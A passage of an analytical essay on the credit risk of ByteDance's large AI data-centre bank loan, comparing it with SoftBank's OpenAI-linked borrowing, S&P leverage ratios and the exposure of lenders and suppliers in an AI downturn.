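If ByteDance paid the rates on SoftBank's April dollar bonds, its interest bill would be $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion a year higher. Part of this gap compensates buyers of SoftBank's fixed-rate bonds for the chance that interest rates rise. But the rating agency S&P also grades SoftBank BB+, the highest rating below investment grade, and investors usually charge such borrowers considerably more because of the risk of default.

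ByteDance's rate is among the lowest that Chinese technology companies have obtained on similar loans, according to 金融界. It also reports that the rate will change if ByteDance extends the loan. The size of the change is not public, but an increase would reduce ByteDance's advantage after three years.

Other profitable technology companies have borrowed by selling bonds. Tencent sold bonds on the international market in October 2026, as Cheng reported. Alphabet, Google's parent, sold A$5.5 billion of notes in six parts, according to FinanceAsia (2026). Such parts usually fall due on different dates, so the borrower doesn't have to refinance everything at once. Like ByteDance, Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, but its shares trade publicly and it publishes audited accounts. ByteDance would probably have to disclose much more about itself to sell bonds on the scale of its loan.

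The loan is very large for a Chinese company. It is about two and a half times Tencent's 2025 capital expenditure, which Simonetta puts at 79.2 billion yuan, and more than one and a half times the 126 billion yuan that Alibaba invested in the year to March 2026. But it is small compared with American spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to $725 billion in 2026, and the loan is about 4% of that.

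ByteDance's loan would add less than 9% to the AI-related debt of large technology companies, which The Next Web puts at more than $350 billion without naming a source. These figures do not support the article's argument that the loan moves a large share of AI borrowing outside the United States.

### What would repay the debt if AI disappointed

ByteDance could repay its banks even if its AI projects earned nothing, provided its other businesses held up. If it spent the whole loan on data centres that proved worthless, it would suffer a serious loss, equal to about nine months of profit at its 2026 rate, but advertising and shopping would still bring in cash. Alphabet's creditors have similar protection.

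Much of SoftBank's new debt, by contrast, pays for one investment, its stake in OpenAI. SoftBank can raise cash from the stake mainly by selling shares or borrowing against them, and both are harder while OpenAI remains unlisted. In March a Hong Kong banker told IFR that his bank was keen to join the bridge loan, partly because OpenAI was on the way to a listing or further share sales. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, and SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% the following Monday.

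The $10 billion loan against OpenAI shares shows how cautious banks can be about such an asset. SoftBank's stake was worth about $110 billion at OpenAI's March valuation, according to The Next Web. If SoftBank had pledged all of it, the shares would still have covered the loan after losing 90% of their value. Yet the talks stalled, and SoftBank reopened them by offering a corporate guarantee, a promise that the company itself would repay (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). The banks presumably doubted that they could sell so many unlisted shares quickly.

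In 2018 SoftBank borrowed $8 billion from ten lenders against its stake in Alibaba, at 150 basis points over Libor. The listed shares were strong collateral because the lenders could have sold them in New York the morning after a default. ByteDance now pays less than half that margin on an unsecured loan. Market conditions have changed since 2018, but the comparison suggests that banks value ByteDance's cash flow very highly.

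SoftBank also owns much besides OpenAI. S&P put its whole portfolio at $320 billion in March and judges its debt by the following ratio:

loan-to-value ratio = debt ÷ value of investments

The ratio was 33%, which implies debt of about $106 billion. S&P would consider a downgrade above 35%, a level the ratio would reach without new borrowing if SoftBank's investments lost about 6% of their value. S&P expected the OpenAI investment to add as much as four percentage points to the ratio, and on 2 March it changed its outlook on SoftBank to negative. A fall in ByteDance's valuation would do less direct harm to its lenders, because ByteDance pays interest from what its apps earn.

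A separate data-centre company may have no other profits or investments. Suppose such a company borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion data centre for one customer. If the customer leaves and the data centre sells for $5 billion, the lenders lose $3 billion. If ByteDance had borrowed the $8 billion itself, its banks would lose nothing from the same fall in value as long as its other businesses could cover the repayments. In return for the greater risk, lenders to a data-centre company often have a claim on the building or the chips, which ByteDance's banks lack.

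ByteDance also depends on this kind of borrowing through suppliers such as Nscale, so its own loans are only part of the debt that its AI plans have created.

### Whether lenders are financing too much capacity

The worry about AI debt is that many companies are borrowing to build data centres on the same assumption, that demand for computing will keep growing quickly. If demand grew more slowly, operators would compete for customers and cut prices. Their income would fall while their loan payments stayed the same, and new chips would reduce the value of the older chips they had pledged as collateral. Many borrowers would then need new loans just as lenders were becoming more cautious.

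The Star's *SoftBank plans US$6.3bil retail bond sale in Japan* (2026) mentions warnings about overcapacity, growing corporate debt and the circular nature of many AI deals. In a circular deal, a supplier helps fund its own customers. For example, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, a large user of its chips, in the funding round that closed in March. Nvidia has a similar arrangement with ByteDance's supplier Aolani, providing both chips and credit support. If Aolani's customers stopped paying, Nvidia could lose future sales and have to cover some of Aolani's obligations.

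SoftBank recorded $3.7 billion of losses in the three months to September after changing its plans for power equipment for American data centres, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply. The losses show that building in a hurry can be expensive, but they do not prove that there is too much computing power, because a company can order the wrong equipment even when demand is strong.

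Credit analysts were also uneasy about SoftBank. In April the research firm CreditSights estimated that SoftBank was about $35.7 billion short of the funds it needed. Later in the year SoftBank offered seven-year bonds to the Japanese public, which passed some of the risk of its OpenAI investment to ordinary savers. Yuuki Fukumoto of the NLI Research Institute said banks found the risk hard to take because of the bonds' length, SoftBank's credit rating and the banks' own weak deposit growth.

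S&P's outlook, the CreditSights estimate and Fukumoto's remarks all concern SoftBank, which has more debt and a riskier main investment than most large technology companies. They are good reasons to worry about SoftBank, but much weaker evidence that lenders have misjudged AI borrowers in general.

It is more troubling that in September banks lent SoftBank 19% more than the $10 billion it had sought, despite S&P's negative outlook on the company. They did so within days of the first reports that ByteDance had increased its own loan by 48%. Lenders may have been satisfied with the price SoftBank offered, but the timing suggests they may also have had surplus money to lend, which probably helped ByteDance too.

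The main reply to these worries is that the largest spenders could write off many data centres and still repay their lenders. The $350 billion of AI-related debt that The Next Web reports is less than half of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. If the two figures cover roughly the same companies, most of the money for AI still comes from their own earnings.

This reply is convincing for companies like Alphabet, but less so for the businesses that depend on them. In a downturn, a profitable company protects itself by cancelling orders and letting contracts expire, and its suppliers lose the income they need to repay their own debts. This could limit losses on the largest companies' loans while increasing losses on loans to their suppliers.

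### Who would bear the losses at ByteDance

The reassuring side of this argument applies to ByteDance at its present profit and with a budget close to the May plan of about $30 billion. It applies less well if ByteDance spends the $100 billion it has discussed for 2027, because misjudging demand could then cost it more than two years of profit.

If ByteDance defaulted after drawing the whole loan and the banks lost 60% of their money, they would lose about $17.8 billion. A bank that had lent $1 billion would lose $600 million, which a large international bank could probably cover from its yearly profit. The danger to the wider financial system would come from losses on several AI loans at once. JPMorgan, for example, is coordinating ByteDance's loan and was one of the five original lenders of SoftBank's bridge loan. Other banks in ByteDance's syndicate may also have lent to its data-centre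 suppliers, which could lose their income in the same crisis.

Nearly 30 banks, rather than bond investors, hold this debt. They can negotiate with ByteDance in private and agree to give it more time to repay, which would be harder with thousands of bondholders. But banks take deposits and lend to many other businesses, so heavy losses could lead them to cut lending to companies with no connection to AI.

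Outsiders would also probably get less warning of trouble with ByteDance's loan than with SoftBank's bridge loan. SoftBank named its lenders, gave the due date and later published how much it still owed, and S&P has said what level of debt could lead it to downgrade SoftBank. ByteDance has published nothing comparable. Bank supervisors can ask its lenders about the loan, but the first sign of a problem for everyone else might be a report that ByteDance was struggling to extend or replace it.
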